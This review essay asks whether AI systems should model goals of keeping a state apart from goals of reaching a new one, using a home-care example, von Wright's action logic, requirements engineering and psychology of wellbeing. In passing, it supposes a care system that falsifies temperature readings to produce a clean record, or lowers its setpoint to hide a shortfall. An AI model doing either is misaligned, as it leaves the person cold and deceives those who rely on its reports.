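# Positive and Protective Goals in AI Systems: Should Keeping a State and Reaching a New One Be Modelled Differently?

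## Background: goals, setpoints and the origin of the distinction

A *positive goal* is a goal to bring about a state that does not hold yet, such as being able to speak Italian. A *protective goal*, which some authors call a negative goal, is a goal to keep or restore a state that already holds or that the person needs, such as being well rested, having a warm house or being free of debt. In artificial intelligence (AI), this raises the question of whether engineers should build both kinds of goal into a system in the same way, or whether keeping a state requires different mechanisms from reaching one. The answer matters most in practice for systems that look after people, because so much of their work is keeping things as they should be.

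### Agents and their objectives

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which senses walls and dirt and steers accordingly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "agentic AI" for partly or fully autonomous systems with a broad range of capabilities, such as robots and virtual research assistants. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. The developer need not write that rule by hand. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that leave an agent open to later correction, describes a set-up in which a developer sets the goal and the agent then acts to optimise it. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the developer writes the goal down.

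An *objective* is a goal in a form that a machine can compute with. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the objective is expressed as a *reward*, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent learns to maximise its expectation of discounted future rewards, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts it. "Expectation" means an average weighted by probability, and "discounted" means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. A *utility function*, an older tool from economics and decision theory, gives a number to each outcome as a whole, higher for better ones. Suppose a concert has utility 10, a quiet evening at home 6, and a wasted trip 0. If there is an even chance that the concert has been cancelled, setting out has an expected utility of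 5, so staying at home, at 6, is the better choice.

The objective a designer gives an AI system can differ from the goal the designer has in mind. Engineers call the task of making the two match *specification*, and Mineault and colleagues summarize it as wanting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say". For example, a designer who wants someone to sleep well but rewards the system for that person's hours in bed has specified a different goal.

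Philosophers and engineers also sort goals into instrumental ones, which serve as means, and terminal ones, which are ends in themselves. Positive and protective goals can each be of either kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes everyday examples of goals, such as an artist trying to make a good piece of art and a small business trying to remain solvent. The artist's goal is positive and the business's is protective. The business owner might value solvency for its own sake or only as a way to keep paying the staff.

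### Homeostasis, setpoints and stressors

Biology and control engineering supply most of the vocabulary for protective goals. *Homeostasis* means keeping a variable within a healthy range by correcting deviations in either direction, as the human body does when it sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold. The *setpoint* is the target value or range, such as 21 degrees on a thermostat. The *deviation* is the distance between the actual value and the setpoint, so a room at 18 degrees has a deviation of 3 degrees. A *stressor* is a condition that pushes the variable away from its setpoint, such as an open window in winter.

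*Control of Equalization of Invariants* (2023), a Russian control theory paper, defines homeostasis formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t and X* the region in which the system functions stably. Homeostasis means that x(t) stays inside X* while outside conditions change. The equations separate outside influences, *v*, from controls, *u*. For a heated room, a cold night is part of *v* and the radiator setting is part of *u*. In the strong form of homeostasis, the measured output at equilibrium stays the same when *v* changes, so the room settles at 21 degrees whatever the weather.

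Many setpoints are ranges, and the deviation is zero anywhere inside the range. *ActTime* (2026), a paper on predicting how measurements over time respond to an agent's actions, applies this to a greenhouse. The permitted temperature range is 15 to 34 degrees, and the deviation is the distance outside that range divided by a scale of 15. At 12 degrees the deviation is 3/15 = 0.2, and at 40 degrees it is 6/15 = 0.4. Carbon dioxide and humidity have their own ranges and scales, so an engineer can compare the three deviations even though the measurements use different units.

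Psychologists have long used the same idea to explain why animals act. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adopts a model from Keramati and Gutkin in which an animal acts to reduce its *drive*, the mismatch between its present internal state and a stable one. In the simplest case, it eats to reduce its hunger.

Eating corrects the deviation but not its cause, so the animal will be hungry again tomorrow. Acting on the deviation is *maintenance*, and acting on its cause is *stressor removal*. The artificial agent in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) is designed to do the second. It has an internal variable called stress, and its "homeostatic deficit" is half the squared distance between its internal state and the setpoint. When stress gets too high, the agent raises its learning rate, which is meant to correct the fault in its policy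 that caused the stress.

### The home-care example

One example is a care system in the flat of an older man who lives alone. It reads a sleep tracker and a thermometer, controls the heating and lights, can telephone his daughter or a repair service, and talks with him. His setpoint for sleep is 7.5 hours a night. Last night he slept for 6 hours, a deviation of 1.5 hours below the setpoint, and sleeping for 9 hours would have been an equal deviation above it. The rooms should stay between 20 and 22 degrees. Company is harder to quantify, but it also has a healthy range, because too few visits leave him lonely and too many tire him.

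The stressor is an old boiler that bangs when it fires at night and wakes him. The system can respond by maintenance, for instance by keeping the lights off for an extra hour so that he makes up some of the lost sleep, but it will have to repeat this after every bad night. Or it can remove the stressor by calling a technician. Switching the boiler off at night would also protect his sleep, but it would sacrifice his warmth by letting the rooms drop below 20 degrees.

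The man also wants to learn Italian, which is the positive goal in the example. He knows none yet, no amount of it would harm him, and he needs months to reach the level he wants. Lessons that run late into the evening cut into the 7.5 hours.

Unlike the animal and the EILS agent, which regulate their own variables, the care system regulates variables that belong to somebody else. That person can disagree about where the setpoint lies or move it.

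### Where the distinction comes from

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, and a co-author who signs as Three Laws stated the distinction for AI in a blog post of 12 January 2025, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025). They argue that designers should stop treating human needs as quantities to increase without limit. For most biological needs, they say, excess harms the need the agent was serving, and a surplus in one need does not make up for a shortage in another. For example, twice the normal amount of food is no substitute for water.

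In a single sentence of the January 2025 post, Pihlakas distinguishes "negative goals" from "positive goals". Negative goals, such as low impact, minimal side effects, keeping future options open and maximising human autonomy, are "about not changing the existing state". Positive goals aim at some new state and are usually the "performance" objectives, the work that the agent is there to do. He makes little use of the distinction and proposes to model both kinds alike. He writes that both can go into one homeostatic reward, with a penalty for each variable's distance from its target, and he also expects agents built this way to be safer. He allows for exceptions, in which some safety considerations would act as hard limits on performance. In an undated forum comment, he sketches such an arrangement, with alignment objectives ranked above performance objectives.

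His "negative goals" cover less than protective goals do. A goal of not changing the existing state, called *non-interference*, restrains the agent but does not require it to do anything about the boiler. A care system that sat idle all night would meet such a goal while the man lay awake. Meeting the man's need for sleep takes action, often a change in the existing state, so the word "negative" fits it poorly.

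The post distils older ones, including "Making AI less dangerous: Using homeostasis-based goal structures" (2017) and a 2018 project proposal on whether people can correct and stop homeostasis-based agents (corrigibility and interruptibility). Pihlakas has since turned to testing, and *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of small simulated worlds in which agents have to respect homeostatic needs. It describes such themes as neglected in the mainstream discussion of AI safety. The 2025 post also opens by saying there has been "very little discussion" of homeostasis in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The narrower question of whether positive and protective goals need different models has had even less attention, at least under those names.

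Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) use similar names for a different distinction in *Positive Alignment*. They call the prevention of harm by AI systems "negative alignment" and the active support of human flourishing "positive alignment", following positive psychology, which added the study of wellbeing to the study of mental illness. They picture harm prevention as hills that turn a system away from bad regions without giving it a destination, and flourishing as a valley that draws it in. The distinction between protective and positive goals instead depends on whether the goal is to keep a state or reach a new one. The man's sleep is a protective goal, but it falls on the positive side of their distinction because it is part of his flourishing.

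Older fields make a similar distinction under other names. Researchers who program software agents distinguish *achievement goals*, which the agent must bring about at some point, from *maintenance goals*, which it must preserve. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) illustrates maintenance goals with a robot that refuels whenever its tank falls below a threshold. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) reports that achievement goals are the most common type in that literature and have had the most attention, and it models only those. One of its examples is the goal of running a hospital, which counts as achieved once medics, water and medicines are in place, although a real hospital must also keep all three in place.

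The lopsidedness can be built into the formalism. In the programming language presented in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent cannot have a goal that already follows from its beliefs. An agent that believes the room is warm therefore cannot have the goal that the room be warm, so it would have no such goal to act on until the warmth was gone.

Psychologists make a related distinction between approach goals, which aim at a wanted outcome, and avoidance goals, which aim to avoid an unwanted one. Engineers separate performance from safety. None of these pairs matches the others exactly. For example, a student who studies to avoid failing an exam has an avoidance goal but no existing state to maintain.

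### Three tests

Whether positive and protective goals differ in kind or only in form depends on what counts as a difference. Three tests (translation, behaviour and failure) make the question precise enough to address with arguments and experiments.

Under the translation test, the two kinds of goal are the same if an engineer can rewrite any goal of one kind as a goal of the other without changing how any course of action ranks. Some goals are easy to rewrite. For example, "Keep the rooms between 20 and 22 degrees tonight" becomes "bring about a morning on which the overnight record shows nothing outside 20 to 22 degrees". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, show a similar equivalence for a related pair of ideas, the properties that developers want an AI system to have and those they do not want. "Everything the system does is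 something we want" and "anything we do not want, the system does not do" are logically equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other.

Jha and colleagues point out that, in practice, the two differ in what an evaluator has to check. Confirming that a system performs a fixed task is usually easier than confirming that it avoids every way of going wrong. A developer may train a model to score better on mathematics and find that it also states more falsehoods than its predecessors. For the man in the flat, one conversation with an Italian waiter is decent evidence that the lessons worked, but evidence that nothing is disturbing his sleep has to come from every night. Translating one kind of goal into the other can therefore preserve the logic and still lose something that an engineer needs.

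The behaviour test compares agents of equal ability in the same surroundings, one with a positive goal and one with a protective goal. The most informative behaviour comes once the target state holds, when an agent might stop, protect that state or keep going. Stopping alone does little to show which kind of goal an agent has, because agents with positive goals may also be meant to stop. Pihlakas's post includes one with the task of making 100 paperclips, which is supposed to stop at about 100. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of protecting something from the effect of having a target with an upper limit.

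The failure test compares how the two kinds of goal go wrong. A positive goal can fail because the agent never reaches it, or because the agent sacrifices too much on the way, as when the Italian lessons run past midnight. A protective goal can fail because the agent lets the state lapse, guards the wrong state, or guards the right one so closely that the man no longer goes out in winter because the street is below 20 degrees. If designers need different safeguards for these failures, that is a reason to keep the two kinds apart even where they can be merged mathematically. Some of the evidence will have to come from experiments like those in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which placed language models in simple control tasks that run over many steps.

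The tests can give different results. Two formally equivalent objectives may differ in how hard they are to learn from experience, and a system trained on one may then fail in ways that a system trained on the other does not.

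## What makes a goal positive or protective: four criteria and the cases that divide them

Before any of these tests can begin, someone must sort goals into the two kinds, and the usual ways of doing so mix several questions together. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the goals of machines such as self-driving cars into "invariant" goals, which are constraints the machine must maintain continuously, and "transient" goals, which guide it toward a specific target. Invariant goals prevent undesirable outcomes but don't ensure progress, while transient goals ensure progress but may allow undesirable outcomes. This division combines a distinction of time (whether a goal applies throughout or only until arrival) with one of value (whether it prevents something bad or makes progress). For a car the two mostly coincide, since it should never hit anyone and should at some point arrive.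 In looking after a person they often don't, since curing an infection, for instance, removes something bad but may take only a week.

Besides time and value, people sort goals by whether the target state is new and whether some amount is enough. The four criteria are therefore time, reference point, direction and shape.

### The four criteria

Let p be a condition that can hold or fail to hold, such as "the rooms are between 20 and 22 degrees" or "the man can follow a conversation in Italian". A goal concerns p over some period, such as a night or a year.

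The criterion of *time* separates reaching p from keeping it. A goal to reach p succeeds if p holds at a single moment, while a goal to keep p requires it to hold at every moment of the period. Agent programs make this distinction between achievement goals, which an agent discards on success, and maintenance goals, which it retains (*What is an intelligent system?*, 2020). The period need not be endless. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) allow for an agent that maintains a situation only until something else becomes true, as when the care system keeps the flat quiet until the man wakes. A goal to keep p can also have exceptions, such as "unless he has opened a window himself".

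The *reference point* is the state of things to which p is compared. The definitions of positive and protective goals already rely on it, since they depend on whether p is new, or whether the person has it, has lost it or needs it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright worked out part of this distinction in the chapter *Act and Ability*. He defined four elementary acts by whether p holds at the start and what would happen "of itself", meaning without anyone's action. In his notation, "T" stands for the passage from one occasion to the next, "¬" for "not" and "d" for doing.

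| Act | Notation | At the start | If nobody acts | Example, with p = "the room is warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing p | d(¬p T p) | not p | still not p | heating a cold room |
| Preserving p | d(p T p) | p | p gives way to not p | heating a warm room on a frosty night |
| Destroying p | d(p T ¬p) | p | still p | airing a warm room until it is cold |
| Suppressing p | d(¬p T ¬p) | not p | p comes about | keeping a larder cool in summer |

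The end state alone does not show whether someone brought it about or preserved it. In von Wright's example, a window can be open because someone opened it or because someone kept it open. Similarly, the same goal can be positive for one person and protective for another. "Be able to order dinner in Italian next June" is positive for the man in the flat, who knows no Italian, and protective for an emigrant who grew up in Naples and is slowly losing the language.

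*Direction* is whether a goal leads towards something good or away from something bad. Software engineers already have terms that reflect this distinction. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2001 survey by Axel van Lamsweerde, lists "achieve" goals, which require a property to hold at some future point, and "cease" goals, which require it to stop holding at some point. "Maintain" and "avoid" goals are the continuous versions, which require a property to hold always or never. Crossing time with direction produces these four types.

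The last criterion is *shape*. A goal is open-ended if more is always better, and it has an "enough" if, beyond some amount, more adds nothing or does harm. The man's sleep has an enough at 7.5 hours. *Where do goals come from?* (2014), a paper on how machines could develop goals of their own, does not count open-ended improvement as a goal in the narrow sense, because it has no end an agent could definitely achieve. Van Lamsweerde's survey includes it as a fifth type, "optimize" goals, which are used to compare behaviours instead of requiring or forbidding them.

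Shape and time are easy to confuse. Regev and Wegmann (2005), in *Where do Goals Come from*, quote a method for finding an organisation's goals in which an achievement goal is met "when the target condition is attained". One of the method's examples of a high-level goal is "Corporate profits maximized", though a company would welcome more profit however much it made. Analysts using the method are also meant to recognise achievement goals by keywords, which include "increase" and "improve" as well as "completed".

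All four criteria give the same answer on simple examples. The man's goal is positive because he wants to reach a command of Italian that he doesn't yet have, it is a good thing to have, and every further word is of some use. The system's goal is protective because it has to keep the rooms as warm as they already are, the purpose is to spare him the cold, and 21 degrees is enough.

### Six hard cases

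Many ordinary goals are less tidy.

| Goal | Time | Reference point | Direction | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from flu | reach | existing state, recently lost | away from illness | enough |
| Eradicating a disease | reach | new state | away from illness | enough (no cases) |
| Keeping up growth of 3% a year | keep | existing rate, but a new level every year | towards wealth | enough for the rate, open-ended for the level |
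| Quitting smoking | reach, then keep | new state for a long-time smoker | away from harm | enough (no cigarettes) |
| Eating when hungry | reach, at every meal | needed state | away from hunger or towards a meal | enough, and excess harms |
| Preserving a dying language | keep | existing state | towards something good | open-ended (more speakers are better) |

Sorting goals by time alone would put recovering from flu in the same class as learning Italian. Sorting them by direction alone would separate the dying language from the warm rooms, although both would disappear if nobody made an effort.

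Eradicating a disease and quitting smoking both end an unwanted state, but they differ in whether the result lasts without further effort. Once the last case of a disease that spreads only from person to person is over, the world stays free of it "of itself", in von Wright's sense, because nobody is left to pass it on. A smoker's abstinence does not last of itself. *Act and Ability* classes smoking as an activity and stopping as an act, and the act takes place at one moment, when the last cigarette goes out. After that short achievement, quitting becomes a protective goal for months, because the craving remains and the former smoker has to keep preventing a return to the old state.

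Whether a goal of steady growth is positive or protective depends on which quantity one looks at. A firm with revenue of 100 that grows by 3% a year will have revenue of about 134 after ten years. The growth rate stays the same while revenue reaches a new high every year. Regev and Wegmann treat steady growth as a *norm*, their word for a stable state that a system tries to maintain, and on that reading the goal is protective. An owner who cares about the revenue itself has a positive goal and would be glad to grow faster.

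Eating restores a state that the body keeps losing. In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr borrow the term "replenishment goals" from psychology for goals like this, which prompt action repeatedly but only on demand. Their example is keeping healthy. The dying language is nearly the opposite case, because keeping it alive means teaching it to children for whom it is new. A protective goal for a community can therefore consist almost entirely of positive goals for its members.

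### Maintenance, restoration, prevention, stressor removal and non-interference

"Protecting" a state covers five different things. Suppose the man's flat is at 21 degrees and a draught comes in under the front door.

If the radiator replaces heat as the draught carries it off, keeping the rooms between 20 and 22 degrees, it is doing *maintenance*. If the door has stood open and the rooms have cooled to 16 degrees, heating them again is *restoration*. In von Wright's scheme, maintenance is preserving, but restoration is producing, the same elementary act as teaching someone Italian. His scheme compares only two successive occasions, so it cannot account for the fact that the flat was warm an hour ago or that the man needs it to be warm. The reference point defined above adds those facts.

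In a heating system, the line between maintenance and restoration depends on the range of temperatures the system tolerates. Regev and Wegmann point out that control engineers set a threshold and act only when the variable crosses it, because correcting every small departure from the norm would take too much effort. Seen closely, keeping a room warm is a series of small corrections, each with a beginning and an end.

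*Prevention* means acting on a deviation before it happens, as when the system has the boiler serviced in October. *Stressor removal* means acting later, once the cause is already at work. The same action can be either, depending on when it comes. *Systemic kappa opioid receptor antagonism accelerates reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which a light came on 30 seconds before a series of 20 mild foot shocks was due to start. A mouse that poked its nose into the correct port before the series began got no shocks, and one that did so after it began was spared the remaining shocks. The experimenters called the first response avoidance and the second escape, and counted both as correct.

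Sealing the gap under the door is also stressor removal, but unlike heating, it has an end point. If the draught adds 2 kilowatt-hours of heating a night, the radiator uses an extra 300 over a 150-night winter and as many again the next winter, whereas sealing the gap takes an hour. Repairing the banging boiler also has an end point, since the job starts with a boiler that wakes the man and ends with one that does not. Regev and Wegmann describe an achievement goal as the corrective action between a starting condition, in which something has drifted or will drift outside the threshold of a norm, and a final condition, in which it is back inside. The boiler repair therefore has the form of an achievement goal, but its purpose is to protect the man's sleep.

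A literal "cease" goal would not secure that purpose. Under van Lamsweerde's definition, the banging has to stop in *some* future state, so a boiler that is silent on Tuesday and bangs again on Wednesday would satisfy the goal. The repair has a real end point because a properly repaired boiler stays quiet without further attention. By contrast, the system can deal with noise from a bar across the street by closing the window, but it has to do so again every evening. Removing a stressor saves effort only to the extent that the stressor stays away on its own. Even after a good repair, the protective goal remains in force, because a different noise, such as the neighbour's dog barking, may start next month.

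*Non-interference* differs from the others because it limits only what the agent itself does. Von Wright's next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, pairs each of the four acts with a forbearance, which means not doing something one could have done. In a warm room, an agent can forbear to destroy the warmth by leaving the window shut, or forbear to preserve it by letting the room go cold on a frosty night. Non-interference permits both, even though the first is good care for the man in the flat and the second neglects him.

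The two forbearances also never occur on the same occasion. If the room would stay warm without help, an agent can destroy the warmth but cannot preserve it, because nothing threatens it. On a mild night, the care system's protective goal therefore requires only that it leave the warmth alone, so it behaves just like a system with a goal of non-interference. In a frost the two behave differently, because the care system has to heat the room. Van Lamsweerde's remark that maintain goals "restrict" behaviour, while achieve goals generate it, fits the mild night better than the frosty one.

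Changing the norm also ends a deviation, but it protects nothing. Regev and Wegmann note that an organisation may respond to a drifting variable this way, adjusting the norm until the present state becomes acceptable. The man has the right to decide that 19 degrees suits him. But if a care system adopted 19 degrees as the norm because the radiator wasn't heating the room enough, it would remove the deviation and leave him cold.

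### Is the difference only one of wording?

"Be healthy" and "not be ill" seem to describe the same goal. One objection to separating positive from protective goals is that if any goal can be worded either way, the distinction belongs to language and not to goals. Engineers routinely reword goals like this. According to van Lamsweerde, analysing an existing system usually produces a list of problems, and negating them yields a first set of goals. For example, "the boiler wakes him at night" becomes "the boiler does not wake him at night". Whether a specification describes reaching something good or avoiding something bad may therefore reflect little more than how the user worded his complaint.

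The health example is weaker than it looks, because its two phrases are not equivalent. A man who is exhausted and out of breath on the stairs may have no illness and still not be healthy, so "be healthy" is the more demanding goal. A fair test needs two phrases that cover exactly the same cases, such as "warm" and "not cold", if "cold" means any temperature that is not warm.

Von Wright's notation shows what such a rewording changes. Let q be "the room is cold", so q is ¬p. Producing warmth, d(¬p T p), becomes d(q T ¬q), which is destroying cold. Preserving warmth, d(p T p), becomes d(¬q T ¬q), which is suppressing cold. The rewording swaps producing with destroying and preserving with suppressing, but it never turns producing into preserving, because only producing involves a change in the room. Van Lamsweerde's types follow the same pattern, with "achieve warmth" becoming "cease cold"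 and "maintain warmth" becoming "avoid cold".

So rewording a goal can change its direction, but not its time or reference point. A room at 21 degrees this evening is already both warm and not cold. Rewording doesn't change the goal's shape either, because whether there is a best amount depends on how outcomes are ranked. "Get as close as possible to 7.5 hours of sleep" and "make the deviation as small as possible" both rank 7.5 hours first and 6 hours level with 9.

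An objector can also change the variable a goal refers to, and this can change the goal's classification under any of the four criteria. If revenue starts at 100, "grow by 3% in each of the next ten years" is equivalent to "reach revenue of 103, then 106.09, and so on up to about 134". The first reads as one protective goal and the second as ten positive ones. Similarly, keeping rooms warm overnight is a protective goal, but obtaining a record that shows they stayed warm is a positive one, because that record doesn't exist in the evening.

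We should settle which variable matters to the person before classifying the goal. The man cares about the temperature of his rooms, not the record. If the record can be wrong, achieving one goal doesn't ensure the other. A system could produce a clean record by falsifying the readings while leaving him cold all night.

Direction still has some merit as a criterion, because some scales have a natural zero. Relief from pain and the pleasure of a good meal lie on opposite sides of a neutral feeling, however they are described. People may respond to that difference even when it doesn't affect their performance. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* reports that people who worked for rewards and people who worked only to escape losses showed no detectable difference in performance but differed in their emotional reactions.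 This is a reason to consider direction when a system talks to the man about his goals. But direction is a poor basis for classifying them, because most variables that a care system regulates have no natural zero.

### Why the reference point comes first

The reference point works best as the main criterion. Direction depends too much on how a goal is worded. Time would group repairing the boiler and recovering from flu with learning Italian. Shape would count making exactly 100 paperclips as protective, because that goal has a stopping point, and rescuing a dying language as positive, because that goal has none.

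The reference point also matches a difference the man would notice. If the Italian lessons fail, he is roughly where he started, apart from the time he spent on them, but if he fails to protect his sleep, he is worse off than before or goes without something he needs.

For this to work with stressor removal, the criterion has to apply to the state a goal serves, not to the means. A quiet boiler may be new, but it serves the man's sleep, so repairing it is protective. Requirements engineers find the state behind a goal by asking "why?", and Regev and Wegmann recommend asking which norm each achievement goal maintains. If we keep asking, though, every goal becomes protective. In their account, a company's highest goal is to survive, and each of its achievements either brings something back towards a norm or is a "learning action", which changes the norms or the ways of acting on them. For a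 person, it is sensible to stop at the first state he values for its own sake. If the man loves Italian for itself, learning it is a positive goal. If he is learning it only because the class gives him company, the lessons serve a protective goal, and the system could let them lapse once his neighbours started to visit.

The criterion does not determine whether the system should hold a state continuously or restore it now and then, or how much is enough, so a designer has to specify these separately. A sensor also cannot determine what a person needs. Someone who has never slept well has no earlier good sleep to restore, so the goal of giving him good sleep is protective only because people need sleep. A further difficulty is deciding how to measure an existing state, and as of what date.

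Reference points also change. Once the man can hold a conversation in Italian, he has an ability he can lose, so a goal that was positive in the spring has become protective by the following winter. The written goal, "he can hold a conversation in Italian", stays the same throughout, and the change from positive to protective doesn't happen on any particular day.

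## Whether human motivation and wellbeing have two sides

The reference point distinguishes positive goals from protective ones, but people may not feel the difference. If they do respond differently to keeping a good thing and to gaining one, a system that serves them has a reason to treat the two kinds of goal differently too. Psychologists have divided human motivation and wellbeing in two in several ways, and these divisions differ slightly from one another.

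### Approach and avoidance

The American psychologist Andrew Elliot made the distinction between approach goals (towards a wanted outcome) and avoidance goals (away from an unwanted one) central to research on achievement. *Centeredness Theory*, a paper on measuring wellbeing, associates approach goals, such as exercising regularly to get fitter, with higher wellbeing.

This is the criterion of direction again. In a 2006 article on approach and avoidance motivation, Elliot explained that approach includes keeping a good situation as well as creating a new one, and that avoidance includes escaping a bad situation as well as preventing one. The man's wish to stay warm and his wish to speak Italian can therefore both be approach goals. Findings about approach and avoidance are only indirect evidence about protective goals.

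The findings do suggest that it matters whether people's goals are to reach something or to avoid something. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* compared the personal goals of depressed people with those of a control group, 93 participants in all. The controls listed an average of 7.18 approach goals and 4.24 avoidance goals, and the depressed participants listed 5.21 and 4.93. The groups differed more in approach goals (about 0.8 standard deviations) than in avoidance goals (about 0.3). They rated their goals as about equally important. The comparison can't show whether the depression or the difference in goals came first, since depression may well reduce the number of things a person wants.

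Larger reviews find a similar pattern. *The 2 × 2 Achievement Goals in Sport and Physical Activity Contexts*, a meta-analysis of 442 correlations, uses Elliot's scheme of four goals, each of which combines approach or avoidance with mastery (doing a task well) or performance (doing better than others). Mastery-approach goals had a correlation of 0.42 with positive feelings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the two kinds of avoidance goal were related to other measures in such similar ways that the reviewers doubted whether the questionnaires measure four separate goals.

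Whether a goal is labelled approach or avoidance can also depend on whether one looks at the goal itself or at the further goal it serves. *Is It Possible to Thrive During a Pandemic?* points out that approach goals can serve an avoidance goal, as when someone takes up healthy habits to avoid falling ill. The paper suggests that this could offset the drain of avoidance on energy and wellbeing, but does not test the idea. Learning Italian for the sake of company would be another example.

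Research on ageing comes closer to the distinction between positive and protective goals. In four studies published in 2006, Natalie Ebner, Alexandra Freund and Paul Baltes asked younger and older adults whether their goals aimed at growth, maintenance or preventing loss. Younger adults mainly reported growth goals, while older adults leaned more towards maintenance and preventing loss. A focus on preventing loss was associated with lower wellbeing among younger adults, but a focus on maintenance was associated with higher wellbeing among older adults. These findings are also correlational, but they count against a general rule that protective goals are less healthy, especially for older adults such as the man in the flat.

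### Loops that close a gap and loops that widen one

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier used ideas from control engineering to describe how such goals might work inside a person. In their account, people repeatedly compare their present state with a reference value and act on the difference. A *discrepancy-reducing* loop shrinks the difference and underlies approach. A *discrepancy-enlarging* loop increases the distance from something unwanted and underlies avoidance. Any direction away from the unwanted state will satisfy an enlarging loop, so Carver and Scheier expected a reducing loop to take over in most cases and provide a destination, as when someone trying to escape loneliness seeks company.

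In Carver and Scheier's scheme, keeping warm and learning Italian both run on the same mechanism, a reducing loop. The gap for Italian starts wide and narrows over months, while the gap for warmth stays close to zero but keeps reopening. Engineers call a reducing loop "negative feedback", which is another reason to be careful with the word "negative" here.

Carver and Scheier added a second loop, which monitors how fast the gap is closing. Progress that is faster than expected feels good, and slower progress feels bad. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (2015), a meta-analysis of 108 samples from 85 studies, found that people who were succeeding in their goals also reported higher wellbeing, which fits this account. If the account is right, a protective goal that is going well should produce very little feeling, because nothing is progressing. The man would notice that his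 Italian had improved, but he wouldn't notice that his flat was warm until it went cold.

Some theorists go further and hold that *all* motivation reduces deviation. The classic examples are drive-reduction theories, which Clark Hull made prominent in the 1940s. The model in which an animal acts to return its internal state to a stable one descends from them. Some early experimental results were hard to reconcile with this view. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to get water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories and so doesn't reduce hunger. The same year, Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that monkeys would repeatedly take mechanical puzzles apart without any food reward.

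Drive reduction can account for any behaviour if a theorist may add a need, with its own setpoint, for every activity an animal enjoys. A defender can therefore reply that rats need sweetness and monkeys need something to do. But used this way, "all motivation reduces deviation" is only a way of writing motives down, not evidence about how rats, monkeys or people are built. It still matters for the translation test because it shows how easily one notation can represent both kinds of goal.

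### Whether flourishing is more than the absence of illness

A related question in mental health research is whether illness and wellbeing are opposites. In the *bipolar* model, they are two ends of one line, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. In the *two-continua* (or dual-continua) model, associated with the American sociologist Corey Keyes, they are separate dimensions that correlate negatively. Only the second model allows for people who have a mental illness but live well, and for people who have no illness but are "languishing".

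Surveys have found both groups. Mason-Stephens, Sgherza and colleagues (2025), in *The dual-continua model of mental health in daily life*, cite a nationally representative American sample in which 15% of people with a current mental illness had moderate or high wellbeing. Morrison, Liu and Zeng, in *Well-being and ill-being on campus*, surveyed 1,581 first-year students in New Zealand and found only a modest inverse correlation between wellbeing and ill-being, with many students' scores far from what a single scale would predict. Low wellbeing may also be an early sign of illness. *Online learning performance and engagement during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a ten-year study by Keyes and others in which people with poor wellbeing were six times as likely to develop a mental illness as those whose wellbeing stayed good or improved.

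Most researchers who have tested the two models favour Keyes's. *The Importance of Measuring Mental Wellbeing in the Context of Psychological Distress* cites a scoping review in which 82 of 83 studies offered some support for two continua. The paper's own results were more mixed. Distress explained 38% of the variance in wellbeing, and wellbeing fell steadily as symptoms of depression grew worse, as would be expected if there were a single continuum. Anxiety and stress did not show that pattern.

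Some of this support depends on the cutoff researchers choose. *The nature of the relation between mental well-being and ill-being*, a 2025 review, mentions a recommendation to treat correlations stronger than −0.40 as evidence for one continuum and weaker ones as evidence for two. Mason-Stephens and colleagues decided before their study that only a correlation stronger than about −0.80 would make two measures redundant. They sent 345 adults in the Buffalo area, nearly half of them with a current disorder, six short surveys a day for a week. When people's distress rose above their own usual level, their pleasant feelings tended to fall (a correlation of −0.60), as did their sense of meaning and vitality (−0.37). The researchers counted both results as support for two continua, but under the −0.40 rule the −0.60 correlation would have counted as evidence for one.

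The −0.60 could be too strong or too weak. Mason-Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping questions probably inflated it, because four of the eight items for pleasant feelings were reverse-scored items such as "sad" and "upset", while the distress items included feeling depressed. Random noise in the answers has the opposite effect, and the standard correction for it would strengthen the figure to about −0.76. The strength of the link also varied widely between people. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it was weaker in people with a depressive disorder, which seems to conflict with the other study's finding that wellbeing declines steadily with depression. Both findings can be true because one study compares different people and the other follows the same person from hour to hour.

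### The case for a single scale

Questionnaires can make one dimension look like two. Russell and Carroll, who helped revive the bipolar view of feelings in 1999, drew attention to the form of the questions. Suppose mood lies on one line and is normally distributed around neutral. One questionnaire records only how far a person is above neutral, another records only how far below, and each gives everyone else zero. Call the mood X, in standard deviations, and the two scores A = max(X, 0) and B = max(−X, 0). One of the scores is always zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is minus the product of their averages, −1/(2π) or about −0.159. Each score has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Their correlation is therefore −0.159/0.341, or about −0.47, even though both scores come from a single quantity.

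If only 80% of the variance in each questionnaire reflects mood and the rest is noise, the correlation shrinks to −0.37. The −0.40 rule would then classify a perfectly one-dimensional mood as two-dimensional. Real questionnaires are rarely this one-sided, but the example shows that a moderate correlation can't establish whether mood has one dimension or two.

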